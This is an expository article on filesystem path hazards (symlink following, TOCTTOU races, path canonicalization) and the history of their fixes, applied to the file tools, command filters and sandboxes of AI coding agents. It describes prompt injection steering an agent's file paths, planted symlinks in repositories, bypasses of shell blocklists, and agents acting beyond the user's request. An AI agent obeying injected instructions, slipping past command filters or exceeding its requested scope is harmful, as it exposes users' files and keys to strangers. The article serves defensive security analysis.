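# What decades of filesystem vulnerability research teach about agent tool interfaces

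## How a path leads to a file, and how AI agents use paths

A path is the text a program uses to name a file, such as `/home/ana/project/report.txt`. The program gives this text to the operating system, which looks up the file. A path may lead to a different file from the one it seems to name, and the same path may lead to one file now and another a moment later. Researchers have described the security flaws that result since the 1970s, and programmers have continued to introduce them, first in mail programs and clean-up scripts, and later in archive tools and the software that runs containers.

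AI agents now work through the same interface. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex couples a language model with tools that act on the user's own machine. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that an agent may carry out hundreds of file operations and shell commands for one task. The agent reaches every file it touches by path. How far the older flaws carry over depends on how an operating system gets from a path to a file and on who chooses the agent's paths.

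### One path, step by step

A Unix filesystem stores a file separately from its names. Each file has an inode, a record that holds its owner, permissions and other metadata. A directory is a list that pairs names with inode numbers, and each pairing is called a hard link. An inode can have several hard links, and according to *symlink(7)*, the Linux manual page on links, later ones are indistinguishable from the first. A symbolic link holds another path, so it points to a name rather than an inode. Unlike a hard link, it can therefore point to a directory or into another filesystem. It can also point to a path where no file exists.

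Suppose a program's working directory is `/home/ana/project`, where `data` is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/2026`. The program tries to open `data/../report.txt`. Under the rules in the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the system follows the path one component at a time, a process called path resolution.

| Component | What the system finds | Where the walk then stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
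| (start) | No slash at the front, so the walk begins in the working directory | `/home/ana/project` |
| `data` | A symbolic link; the system first resolves the path that it holds | `/srv/shared/2026` |
| `..` | The parent of the directory where the walk now stands | `/srv/shared` |
| `report.txt` | An entry that pairs this name with inode 5120 | the file |

The program ends up with `/srv/shared/report.txt`. Simplifying the path as text, by cancelling `data` against the `..` after it, would give `/home/ana/project/report.txt`, and both files may well exist. Inode 5120 may also have a second hard link, such as `/srv/archive/march.txt`. Writing to `report.txt` would then change what a reader of `march.txt` gets. Neither path contains a symbolic link, so simplifying or resolving them would not reveal the connection.

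A path that begins with a slash starts at the root directory. The process needs search permission on every directory along the way, and Linux returns an error after following 40 symbolic links. The last component need not exist, because the program may be about to create it. If the last component is a symbolic link, opening it normally follows the link, while deleting or renaming it acts on the link itself. Nearly every system call (a request from a program to the operating system) follows symbolic links earlier in the path. *symlink(7)* lists one exception, the Linux call `openat2`, which lets a program turn this off.

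### Names move, handles stay

The result of a walk holds only for that walk. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes how the kernel, the core of the operating system, maps a path to its file again at each use. Between two uses, anyone with write access to a directory along the path can rename an entry in it, delete the entry or replace it with a symbolic link. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification* (Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, 2008) calls the mapping "mutable by design", and ordinary work depends on it. For example, many editors save a document by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which gives the same path a new inode.

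When a program opens a file, the call returns a handle, which on Unix is a small number called a file descriptor. Later reads and writes go through the handle without another walk. According to the manual page *open(2)*, the handle keeps referring to the same file even if someone later removes the path or makes it refer to a different file. Bishop and Dilger compare a path to a chain of indirect pointers, any of which someone may switch, and a descriptor to a direct pointer. The file's contents can still change, because another program with write access can alter the same inode. A program can also hold a handle to a directory and start later walks from there. This fixes the starting point, but the remaining components of the path can still change.

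Bishop and Dilger put the weakness of paths into a formula. Let w(I, o) be true if some untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the time interval I. For a path that runs through the directories d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f),

where ∨ means "or". One replaceable directory makes the whole path unreliable, however well the file at the end is protected. If a component is a symbolic link, every component of the path that it holds joins the list. Unix programmers have long had an option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, that makes an open fail on a symbolic link, but it applies only to the last component. It concerns f and leaves d₁ to dₙ alone.

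### Three hazards and their catalogue numbers

Three hazards follow, and each has an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software flaw run by the American non-profit MITRE. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number instead identifies one particular disclosed flaw, usually in one product. For example, CVE-2025-59536 is a flaw in Claude Code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10 and falls under CWE-94, code injection. A CVE number shows that a flaw existed and who was affected, but it is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw.

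Link following occurs when a program treats a name as an ordinary file, but the name is a link and the program acts on its target. MITRE's *CWE-59* covers the flaw in general, including hard links and Windows shortcuts, and its *CWE-61* covers Unix symbolic links. MITRE classes the Unix version as a composite, a weakness that requires several others at once: predictable names, wrongly set permissions, a race, and a name that no longer maps to the right object. Removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk. This description fits attacks on temporary files better than it fits a link that was in a project folder from the start, which an attacker can use without winning a race. MITRE advises analysts to look for the root cause of each case before assigning it to *CWE-61*. In the same entry, MITRE adds that a program which starts other programs may be exposed through any of them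 that follows links. This applies to an agent with a shell, which spends much of its time starting other programs. MITRE thinks such flaws are fairly common but rarely reported.

The second hazard is the TOCTTOU race, short for "time of check to time of use" and often written TOCTOU. MITRE's *CWE-367* defines it as a case where a program checks the state of a resource, the state changes, and the program then uses the resource although the check no longer holds. *Operating System Integrity in OS/VS2* (McPhee, 1974), an article about an IBM mainframe system, had already located the problem in "a time interval between a validity-check and the operation" that relies on it. When several tasks run concurrently, the values behind the check "can deliberately be changed" during that interval, and the system then performs an invalid operation. The race is not limited to files, but the interval is easy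 to leave open there because a program can check a path and then use the same path again.

Bishop and Dilger identify two conditions that must both hold for a file race to be exploitable. The programming condition holds when one operation follows another and relies on it, and what a name refers to could change in between. If both operations use a handle, or if the first opens the handle that the second uses, this condition is not met and the race cannot occur. The environmental condition, expressed by w(I, f), holds when an untrusted party can change the binding during that interval. The same program may therefore be safe in a private directory and open to attack in a shared one, and a person cannot tell which from the source code alone. The textbook example, a privileged Unix program that checks a user's permission on a path and then opens the path, meets both conditions whenever the user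 controls a directory along the path.

The third hazard is faulty canonicalization or comparison. A program that has to stay inside one directory often checks whether the requested path begins with that directory's path. MITRE's *CWE-22*, the entry for path traversal, includes a sample program that makes this check before it deletes a file. The check accepts any path that starts in the safe directory, including one that climbs out again through `..`. MITRE advises canonicalizing the path first (converting it to one standard form with its links and `..` resolved) and then comparing. Cleaning up the text alone isn't enough, because that doesn't resolve links. In the example of `data/../report.txt`, it produces a path inside the project, but the file is outside.

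A program can still go wrong with a correct canonical path. The filesystem may treat two different strings as the same name, for instance when it ignores letter case, and MITRE classes this name equivalence as a type of canonicalization error. Someone may also replace one of the path's directories after the program compares the path but before it opens the file. The program then reaches the wrong file even though the comparison was sound. This is a TOCTTOU race, and it may well result in link following. MITRE notes that races and symbolic-link flaws overlap but are not the same, and many real cases carry more than one of the catalogue's numbers. The catalogue also marks path traversal as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products, but its examples are tools that manage models and datasets, so the mark doesn't measure how common the flaw is in agents.

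### Whose authority, whose path

A symbolic link doesn't give a user any new permissions. Linux ignores the link's own permissions and checks those of the directories and file it leads to, so a user who links to a file they aren't allowed to read still can't read it. The link becomes dangerous when a program that is allowed to read the file follows the link for that user. For this reason, the early literature is mostly about programs that run as root, the Unix administrator account with full privileges. Bishop and Dilger studied these programs because the system delegates privilege to them, and observed that most attacks went through them and few through the kernel.

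Programs that run as root are the extreme case, but MITRE considers any program a possible target if it can do something the attacker may not do. The risk depends on the difference in authority between the program that opens the file and whoever chose the path or can change where it leads. If the program has more authority, anyone who influences the path can use that authority; otherwise, a wrong path is a mistake that harms only the person who made it.

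A user starts a coding agent in a project directory, called the workspace, and describes a task. The model cannot access files directly. It issues tool calls, which are structured requests such as an instruction to read the file at a given path. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out each call and returns the result, which the model uses to decide on its next call. Zhong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tool for files. A file tool is a harness function that performs one fixed operation, such as reading, writing or editing the file at a path the model supplies. A shell tool runs any command the model writes. Both act with the user's privileges unless something restricts them, so the agent can access the user's login keys as easily as the source code in the workspace.

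The model, then, chooses the path, and the harness uses it with the user's authority. Third parties often influence that choice, because the model reads project files, bug reports and web pages that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in such content, which lets a stranger choose a path indirectly. A stranger can also redirect a request without influencing the model, because a software repository can contain symbolic links. If `notes.txt` in a downloaded project is a link to something outside the project, a model can reasonably ask for `notes.txt`, and the harness will follow the link unless its programmers have guarded against this.

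Agents normally lack one protection that the older privileged programs had. Unix permissions are based on accounts, and a privileged program has a different account from the person who runs it, so the system can distinguish the two. An agent normally runs under the user's own account, so the permission check can't distinguish the agent opening a private key from the user opening it. Any such distinction has to be made by the harness or another layer.

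### Three guardrails and what each has to go on

Harnesses usually offer three guardrails: policies on which paths file tools may use, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes around the shell. Zhong and colleagues compared six products, which had the following defaults.

| Harness | File tools in the project | File tools outside it | Built-in shell filter | Shell sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
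| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | about 150 rules | opt-in |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, denies writing | 120 rules | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 rules | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | denies | 75 rules | opt-in |
| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | denies | 122 rules | opt-in |

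"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside.

Because the harness implements the file tools itself, it receives the operation and the path before a call runs, and a path policy can allow the call, deny it or ask the user. But the path is text that a model wrote. To decide whether it lies in the project, the harness must canonicalize it and compare it with the project's path. The harness must then open the same file that it checked. All three hazards can arise during these steps. The policy also covers only the file tools, so a model that is barred from reading a file through them can often print it with a shell command.

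Filters are meant for that second route. A filter matches a command's text against patterns, but that text is weak evidence of what the command will do to files. Different commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can depend on where it runs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine build in a project with a malicious dependency. The build script reads the user's login key, but the only thing the filter or the user can check is a familiar build command. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a project that used a language model to look for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, then ran the candidate bypasses to confirm that they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

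A sandbox works a level lower, using features of the operating system. Docker and Bubblewrap build a restricted view of the filesystem for the command, and Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, restricts what a running process may open. These restrictions apply to the actual file accesses, regardless of how the command was worded or which links were on the path. However, a sandbox does not distinguish the files a task requires changing from the other files within its boundary, and a legitimate command that needs a file outside the boundary fails. The fallback in the table exists because of such failures. It returns the decision to the user, who again has only the command to look at. The sandboxes in the table also cover only the shell, while file tools run outside them, in the harness.

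### Accident and manipulation

An agent can reach the wrong file without anyone trying to make that happen. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of file misuse. A wrong action by the model was a cause in 130 of them, and prompt injection was a cause in 21. People post the incidents that strike them, so these counts don't show how often either happens. Rashidi cites a measured rate of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting for actions that were harmless in intent but went beyond the request.

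Without the word "deliberately", McPhee's description also covers accidents. A code formatter, a second agent or the user may change a file after an agent reads it but before the agent writes its own version, which then overwrites their work. A check that catches 99 of 100 such collisions is good protection against accidents, but it may be very little protection against an attacker, who looks for the hundredth case and makes it happen. Tsafrir and colleagues report that attackers can win with near certainty many races that programmers had dismissed as improbable. Protection against attacks does not guarantee much protection against accidents either. For example, an agent in a sandbox that no link can cross can still delete a week of unsaved changes inside the workspace.

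## Checking permission before opening a file: privileged Unix programs

If the owner of a Unix program sets its setuid bit, anyone who starts the program runs it with the owner's privileges instead of their own. A setuid program owned by root can open every file on the machine, so it has to check which files the person who started it could have opened without it. For this purpose, Unix keeps both a real user ID, which identifies that person, and an effective user ID, which normally determines what the program may open.

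In 1979, Version 7 Unix introduced the `access` system call, which takes a path and reports whether the real user may read or write the file there. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) reconstructs the intended use: a privileged program calls `access` on a path and, if permission is granted, calls `open` on the same path. But `open` resolves the path again, this time with root's privileges, and by then the path may refer to another file. FreeBSD's manual later warned that `access` "should never be used".

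Dean and Hu looked for a description of this race published between 1979 and 1992 and found none, although Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, who both helped develop Unix, agreed that it was folklore by the late 1980s. Even Matt Bishop's well-known 1987 guide to writing setuid programs does not mention it.

This flaw was documented in xterm, the terminal window of the X graphical system. xterm could log a session to a file of the user's choice, and on many machines it ran as root. UC Davis' *Vulnerability Description* traces the flaw to xterm calling `access` on the log file's name and then `open`. Because the log was usually in the user's home directory, the user could swap the file between the two calls and have xterm write to a file that only root may change. CERT's *xterm Logging Vulnerability*, an advisory from the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to software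 flaws, warned of it in November 1993. INCIBE's *CVE-1999-0965* (1997), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw 6.2 out of 10.

The official patch turned logging off by default, and CERT cautioned that a variation of the flaw remained for anyone who turned it back on. Sites that could not upgrade were told to delete the feature from the source code. Columbia University wanted to keep logging, and Suarez (1995), in *safe logging xterm*, describes a version that gives up root privileges at startup and takes them back only when it needs them. Researchers looked for alternatives to that fix over the next fifteen years, but most of their proposals have since been broken.

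### Searching source code for the race

Bishop and Dilger wanted to find such flaws before anyone installed the program. A tool that reads source code can test only the programming condition, one of their two conditions for an exploitable race, so a person has to check the environmental condition on each system. Their prototype, a pattern-matching Perl script, searched each function for two file operations whose path arguments were spelled identically.

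They ran it on version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail server that attackers had repeatedly broken into. The script reported 24 suspicious pairs, and 5 remained after manual analysis. In the worst of these, sendmail read the permissions of a mail file by name, delivered the message, and later set the permissions by name again. An attacker who replaced the file in between could transfer its permissions to another file, for instance making the protected list of hashed passwords readable by everyone. Sendmail 8.7 fixed this by using `fchmod`, which changes permissions through a handle.

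Of the 19 false alarms, some were pairs in which the second call ran only if the first had failed, others were pairs in which the same variable held a different path by the time of the second call, and one was part of a text string. The pairs the script missed matter more than the false alarms. It missed a pair if the program had copied the path into a second variable, if the two calls were in different functions, or if one call used a name and the other a handle. It also could not tell whether `/tmp/x` and `../tmp/x` were the same file, because that depends on the working directory when the program runs.

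Better engineering can remove only some of these gaps. Bishop and Dilger use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable race. Any practical analyser will therefore miss some flaws, raise false alarms, or do both. Such tools are still useful. A later one, MOPS, found 41 file races in Red Hat Linux 9. But a programmer who has found an `access`/`open` pair still needs something to replace it with.

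### Why more checking is not enough

An obvious idea is to check again after opening. The inode is a fixed identifier, so perhaps enough calls and comparisons would expose any swap. Programmers widely believed that this could not work, and Dean and Hu proved it. Their Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

- A setuid program can find out whether the real user may open a file only through the path, not through a handle.
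- No single call both checks permission and returns a handle or some other unchangeable identifier of the file.
- The attacker can win every race against the program.

Under these assumptions, no setuid program can use the two calls securely. The proof treats any attempted solution as a sequence of calls, some of which check permission while the others do something else, such as opening the file or reading its inode number. The attacker makes the name refer to a permitted file just before each permission check and to the forbidden file just after it. For a program that checks and opens twice and then compares the results, this gives:

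| Program's call | File behind the name | What the program learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| check | permitted | the user may read it |
| open | forbidden | its inode number |
| check | permitted | the user may read it |
| open | forbidden | the same inode number as before |

Every check succeeds, and all the other calls operate on the same file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect, no matter how many calls the programmer adds.

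A fix must therefore violate one of the assumptions. Dean and Hu suggest a new option for `open` that would make the kernel apply the real user's permissions, so that checking and opening become one operation, but this requires changing every kernel. Bishop had proposed a version of `access` that takes a handle. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that it cannot exist: several paths may lead to the same inode, and the user may be allowed to follow only some of them. Dean and Hu wanted a fix that would run on existing systems without switching user IDs, so the only assumption they could drop was that the attacker always wins the race.

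### Repeating the check

Their program calls `access` and `open` once in the ordinary way and then repeats the pair k times, each time verifying that it has opened the same file as before. This makes 2k + 2 calls, which alternate between checking and opening. The attacker needs the permitted file at every check and the same forbidden file at every open, so they must swap files in each of the 2k + 1 gaps between calls. If every swap succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability of about

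p^(2k+1).

The program's work grows in proportion to k, while the attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially. Dean and Hu borrowed the idea from cryptography, where it is called hardness amplification.

To estimate p, they wrote an attack program and ran it against the unrepeated pair (k = 0). On a single-processor FreeBSD machine it won 14 times in a million trials, so p was about 0.000014. A single repetition would reduce the attacker's chances to p³, or about 3 in 10¹⁵. The table gives the formula's results at k = 7, the value they recommended, for all four of their machines and for a hypothetical attacker who wins 99 races out of 100.

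| Machine | Wins at k = 0 | p | p¹⁵ (k = 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux, one processor | 1 in 1,500,000 | 0.0000007 | 2 × 10⁻⁹³ |
| FreeBSD, one processor | 14 in 1,000,000 | 0.000014 | 2 × 10⁻⁷³ |
| SunOS, early 1990s workstation | 1,316 in 1,000,000 | 0.0013 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Solaris, two processors | 117,573 in 1,000,000 | 0.12 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Hypothetical | | 0.99 | 0.86 |

Fifteen races are hardly better than one against the hypothetical attacker. Bringing that attacker's chances below one in a million would take 687 repetitions. Adding races reduces the chance of a successful attack greatly if p is small but very little if p is close to 1, so the scheme's security depends on p, which the programmer can measure but does not control.

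The measurements show that p depends heavily on the machine. On one processor, a program usually runs undisturbed for tens of milliseconds, and a faster processor gets more done in that time. Dean and Hu use this to explain why the old workstation lost the race so much more often than the newer single-processor machines. With two processors, the attacker runs at the same time as the victim, which removes this advantage.

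Dean and Hu wrote that the greatest threat was an attacker who managed to synchronise exactly with the program, making p ≈ 1. When they slowed their own program down to make the races easy, their attack succeeded almost every time, even for moderately large k. To prevent this synchronisation, they inserted random delays. With the delays, the attack still won 99,992 of 100,000 trials on Linux at k = 0, but only 43,479 at k = 1 and 550 at k = 5, roughly as the formula predicts. However, all of these figures came from an attack program that Dean and Hu had trouble tuning even for k = 1, and a stronger attack would have a higher p.

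### An attacker who sets the odds

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) replied with a paper under the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, which challenged the assumption about p but not the theorem. How long the kernel takes to resolve a path depends on what the path leads through. Because the attacker supplies the path in these races, they can slow the victim's lookups and have plenty of time for each swap. Ordinary side effects also let other users see when the victim had begun a call, so an attacker didn't have to guess the length of a random delay.

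At k = 7, the attack by Borisov and colleagues won 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. Even at k = 1,000, where the attacker has to win 2,001 races in a row, it succeeded in 83 of 100 trials on Linux, which corresponds to a p of about 0.9999. They also tried a stronger defence of their own, which shuffled the order of checks and opens so that the attacker could not know which file to have ready. With k at 100, they broke that defence in 19 to 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system. Dean and Hu had expected faster processors to make the race harder to win, but the new attack exploited the gap in speed between processor and disk, so faster processors helped the attacker.

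Hu conceded on his publication list, which Tsafrir and colleagues quote, that the scheme had been "beautifully and thoroughly demolished". He added that the theory was still valid but relied on the attacker having a real chance of losing races. That is a fair reading, because the formula p^(2k+1) is correct for any p, including 0.9999.

### One component at a time

David Wagner, one of the four people behind the attack, then helped build the next defence with Tsafrir and colleagues. They noticed that Dean and Hu's program resolves the entire path at every call, so an attacker can lengthen each interval by lengthening the path. Their version resolves the path in user code, one component at a time. It repeats the check on the first component alone, moves into that directory, and only then looks at the next component. When it meets a symbolic link, it reads the path stored there and processes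 it the same way. A longer path therefore creates more races, but each one stays short.

They tested this against an attacker with help that no real one would get. The defending program announced each step in shared memory before taking it, and the attacker had processors to itself. Across five multiprocessor machines, the attacker's chance of winning a round peaked at nearly 6%. If a round takes time t and the attacker wins it with probability p, then k consecutive wins take an expected time of

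B = t / p^k.

Here p refers to a whole round, not to a single swap. The factors work against each other, since slowing the defender down helps the attacker win more often but also makes every attempt take longer. On the most vulnerable machine, the expected time for an attack to succeed was a little over a month at k = 7, two and a half years at k = 8 and 53 years at k = 9. On network filesystems, the machine that had been most resistant with a local disk became the most vulnerable, with an expected time of less than a year at k = 9. The method also worked only for files that already existed, so it did not prevent the related races in creating temporary files.

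Tsafrir and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments were not a proof, and that their method assumes an attacker cannot consistently slow down operations on a path with only one component. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) refuted this assumption in *Exploiting Unix File-System Races via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*. They defeated the component-by-component check by making the kernel slow at looking up even a single name. Johnson had also worked on the 2005 attack.

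The same technique broke a very different defence. Tsyrklevich and Yee (2003), in *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses*, had put the protection in the operating system so that vulnerable programs would not need rewriting. Their module for the OpenBSD kernel recorded the latest operation on each inode. If another process then tried something that would interfere, such as deleting a file that a program had just checked with `access`, the module suspended that process so that the program could finish. The pause normally lasted two seconds plus an amount that depended on how busy the machine was. The module stopped all four attacks they tried and slowed a large compilation by only 2%.

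Suspending a process does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, because the program loses only a few seconds. However, the pause protects the process under attack only if that process finishes before the pause ends. Tsyrklevich and Yee acknowledged that their module didn't enforce this and that they had chosen the pause's length by trial and error. They also knew of a shell-script race that the module would miss, because the process that made the check had exited before another process used the result.

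Cai and colleagues concluded more broadly that a kernel detector will protect a program imperfectly unless it has a model of that program. Two calls on the same file reach the kernel without any indication of whether the programmer meant the second to depend on the first. Course slides from UC Riverside still included this point in spring 2025.

### Letting the kernel check as it opens

Columbia's repair of xterm avoids the race by having the program take on the user's identity before it calls `open`. The kernel then checks the user's permissions during the same path lookup that produces the handle. An attacker can still swap files, but the program can only open a file that the user could have opened directly. Theorem 1 does not apply because the program no longer checks permission on the path separately.

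Switching user IDs reliably is difficult. Dean and Hu call the Unix functions for doing so a "rats nest" because the same call with the same arguments may behave differently on different systems, and it may fail silently. A program that ignores such a failure goes on to open the file as root. A cleaner approach is to start a child process that permanently gives up its privileges, opens the file and passes the handle back. Borisov and colleagues implemented and recommended this, but starting a process takes time. On Linux, this approach took 135 microseconds per file, compared with 3 for the unsafe check-then-open pair and 30 for Dean and Hu's method at k = 7. Tsafrir and colleagues objected that dropping privileges is no more portable in a child than in its parent, and that systems also differ in how one process passes a handle to another.

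Dropping privileges also requires a second account to drop to. A coding agent normally runs under its user's own account and has no second account unless someone creates one for it.

### Checking the handle instead of the name

Another approach is to open the file first, examine it through the handle, and then use the same handle. Sendmail's use of `fchmod` is an example. Nobody can change which file an open handle refers to, so this approach is sound for checking any property of the file itself, such as its owner or whether it is a regular file.

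A root program cannot determine from an open file alone whether another user has permission to reach it. If a file is readable by everyone but lies in a private directory, other users cannot get to it, yet a root program that inspects the open file sees only that everyone may read it. Tsyrklevich and Yee had recommended checking the open file's permissions as a replacement for `access`, and Tsafrir and colleagues pointed out why this fails.

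The remedy is to check every directory as well. *Portably Preventing File Race Attacks with User-Mode Path Resolution*, a follow-up by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues to their 2008 paper, describes a method that still walks through the path in user code but drops the repeated races. The program holds a handle to each directory it reaches, reads the owner and permissions through that handle, and works out whether the user may continue. This no longer depends on speed, but the program must reproduce the kernel's permission rules. Cai and colleagues judged the method sound only where the plain Unix permission bits alone determine access. If the system also uses access control lists, which grant rights to particular users, the program's result may differ from the system's.

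Opening a file before checking it is also risky, because `open` itself can do damage. It can empty an existing file, if the program asked for that, or rewind a tape. If the name belongs to a pipe, the call may wait forever. A program can avoid emptying the wrong file by opening it without the option to empty it, then emptying it through the handle after the check.

### Safe names and unsafe names

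*Where Do You Want to Go Today?* (Chari, Halevi and Venema, 2010) focuses on the harm that races do rather than on the races themselves. Postfix, a mail system Venema wrote, refuses to deliver into a mailbox that is a symbolic link or has several hard links. Chari, Halevi and Venema argued that this is too strict as a general rule, because some programs use links legitimately, and also too lax, because an attacker can replace a directory further up the path.

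Their alternative depends on who can influence a name. They call a user a manipulator of a name if resolving it visits any directory that the user owns or can write to. A name is safe for a user if its only manipulators are that user and root. On a typical system:

| Name | Manipulators | Safe for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/etc/passwd` | root | everyone |
| `/home/joe/mbox` | root, joe | joe |
| `/tmp/amanda/foo` | every user | nobody |

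The routine, `safe-open`, resolves a path one component at a time. While it has visited only safe directories, it behaves like ordinary `open`. Once it has visited an unsafe one, it will not follow symbolic links or `..` for the rest of the path, or open a file that has more than one hard link. Chari and colleagues prove that if a file has a safe name for some user, `safe-open` will not open it for that user through an unsafe name.

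The proof has two cases. If the file has several hard links, the routine refuses to open it, because it is already in unsafe mode when it reaches the file. If the file has only one hard link, only one path without symbolic links leads to it from the root directory, and every directory on that path is safe. An unsafe name must therefore pass through a directory outside that path. To get back onto the path, the routine would have to follow a symbolic link or `..`, which it does not allow in unsafe mode.

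The safety of `safe-open` depends little on timing. On Unix, only someone who can already change what a path resolves to can give others that ability, and only root can give up its own. An attacker who has planted a link in a directory therefore cannot make the directory look safe before the routine checks it, however long the lookup takes. The remaining races involve changes by root or by the victim. For example, if an attacker puts a link in a shared directory and the victim then closes the directory to other users, `safe-open` classifies the directory as safe and follows the link.

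The guarantee also fails if the same filesystem appears at two places in the directory tree, one safe and one unsafe. Network filesystems can cause the same problem, because a directory that looks safe remotely may be unsafe locally. The guarantee doesn't cover files that have no safe name. The version that runs as an ordinary library needs permission to read every directory on the path, whereas `open` needs only permission to search them.

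Even so, Chari and colleagues inserted the rule between programs and the system library on Fedora, Ubuntu and FreeBSD, and concluded that systems could use it throughout without breaking real software. They also found several previously unknown weaknesses, in which root processes wrote to directories that less privileged system processes controlled. Kupsch and Miller (2008), in *How to Open a File and Not Get Hacked*, had independently developed criteria for a safe path and a library of replacement functions for opening files.

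`safe-open` protects one account from another, which limits how much it can help an agent. A downloaded project sits in directories the user owns, so the routine treats those directories as safe and follows any symbolic link that a stranger put in the project. Confining a program to one directory requires a different rule, such as having the kernel refuse any step that leads out of it.

### Why lower odds did not hold

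The comparison with cryptography was misleading. The chance of guessing a secret key depends on the key's length, which the defender chooses. In a file race, the attacker's chance depends on how long the victim takes to work through a path and directories that the attacker has prepared. Dean and Hu measured p, the attacker's chance of winning a race, as though it were a property of the machine. Tsafrir and colleagues removed the attacker's most obvious way of raising it, but Cai and colleagues found another. The kernel detector had the same weakness because it relied on a time limit. Each of these defences needed some operation to be fast, but Unix does not guarantee that a lookup will be.

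An attacker can also try again. Dean and Hu's million trials on FreeBSD took about 13 hours, so even their modest attack, with odds of 14 in a million, would have succeeded against the unprotected pair of calls roughly once an hour. The methods that survived rely on the kernel, rather than on speed, to enforce permissions and keep a handle bound to its file. When they fail, the cause is a condition an administrator can look for, such as a user ID that did not change or a filesystem mounted twice.

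The problem remains. A developer writing on Planet GNOME (2026), which collects blogs by contributors to the GNOME Linux desktop, describes opening a file across a security boundary as "extremely hard" when processes on both sides share a directory tree. Repeated checks still help against accidental collisions, because in those cases nobody is deliberately slowing down the lookup.

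## Links in shared directories: Unix temporary files and Windows junctions

The programs in the previous section opened paths that their users supplied, but attackers have also exploited programs that choose every path themselves. Most programs need temporary files, and on Unix they usually put them in `/tmp`, a directory where any account can create files.

Suppose a backup program that runs as root always writes its log to `/tmp/backup.log`. Any user can create a symbolic link with that name in advance and point it to the system's password file. When the program opens its log for writing, the kernel follows the link, and the program overwrites the password file. The attacker needs to know the name but doesn't need to win a race. A link to a file that doesn't exist yet can also do damage, because the program will create the file. For example, ordinary users can't log in while `/etc/nologin`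 exists.

A more careful program first checks that the name is free, so the attacker has to create the link after the check but before the program creates the file. Varying the name helps only if nobody can guess it. *RaceGuard* (Cowan, Beattie and colleagues, 2001) notes that a determined attacker would eventually guess a name produced by `mktemp`, a standard library function for generating temporary file names.

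Unix systems set the sticky bit on `/tmp`, which allows only a file's owner, the directory's owner or root to delete or rename the file. Once the backup program's log exists, other users can't replace it with a link. But they can still create a file or link with that name before the program does. They can also replace their own entries at any time, so an attacker can leave a harmless file in place while the program checks it, then swap it for a link.

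### How common the flaw was

Tsafrir and colleagues counted 450 "symlink attack" entries in the US National Vulnerability Database by 5 September 2007, including 73 from 2001 and 106 from 2005. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) found 20 CERT advisories on file races from 2000 to 2004, and in 11 of them the attacker could become root. The affected programs included the standard command shell and the Netscape browser.

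Temporary files accounted for much of the problem. When Cowan and colleagues searched another vulnerability database for "race", they got 75 results. Excluding entries that contained "tmp" or "temp" left 24, and a random sample suggested that many of those were about temporary files too.

The total has kept growing. *Improper Link Resolution Before File Access ('Link Following')*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), contains 2,314 records. It covers links in any location and combines CVE entries with GitHub's, so it may count the same flaw twice.

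### Races without an explicit check

Wei and Pu set out to list every pair of Linux system calls that could produce a file race. The first call in a pair establishes something about a path, such as that a file exists there, and the second relies on it. Some first calls are explicit checks (`stat` or `access`). Others establish the same fact as a side effect. For example, after a program creates a file, it assumes that the name refers to that file. Their lists give 224 pairs, with some calls counted under more than one type of object.

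| What the second call does | After an explicit check | After another operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creates a file | 8 | 8 |
| Creates a directory | 4 | 4 |
| Creates a link | 6 | 6 |
| Uses or changes a file | 12 | 78 |
| Uses or changes a directory | 14 | 84 |
| Total | 44 | 180 |

Only a fifth of the pairs contain an explicit check, so a programmer who looks for checks will overlook most of the possible races.

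Wei and Pu recorded the system calls of about 130 utilities on Red Hat Linux 9. They ignored files in directories that only root can change, because an attacker cannot redirect names there. They found five potential flaws elsewhere, none of which began with an explicit check.

| Program | Pair of calls | Possible result | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vi, a text editor | `open`, `chown` | A user comes to own the password file | Confirmed |
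| rpm, a software installer | `open`, `open` | Root runs a command the attacker wrote | Confirmed |
| emacs, a text editor | `open`, `chmod` | Everyone can read the protected password hashes | Confirmed |
| gedit, a text editor | `rename`, `chown` | A user comes to own the password file | Attack very rarely worked |
| esd, a sound server | `mkdir`, `chmod` | Everyone gets full access to a user's home directory | Not tested, already reported |

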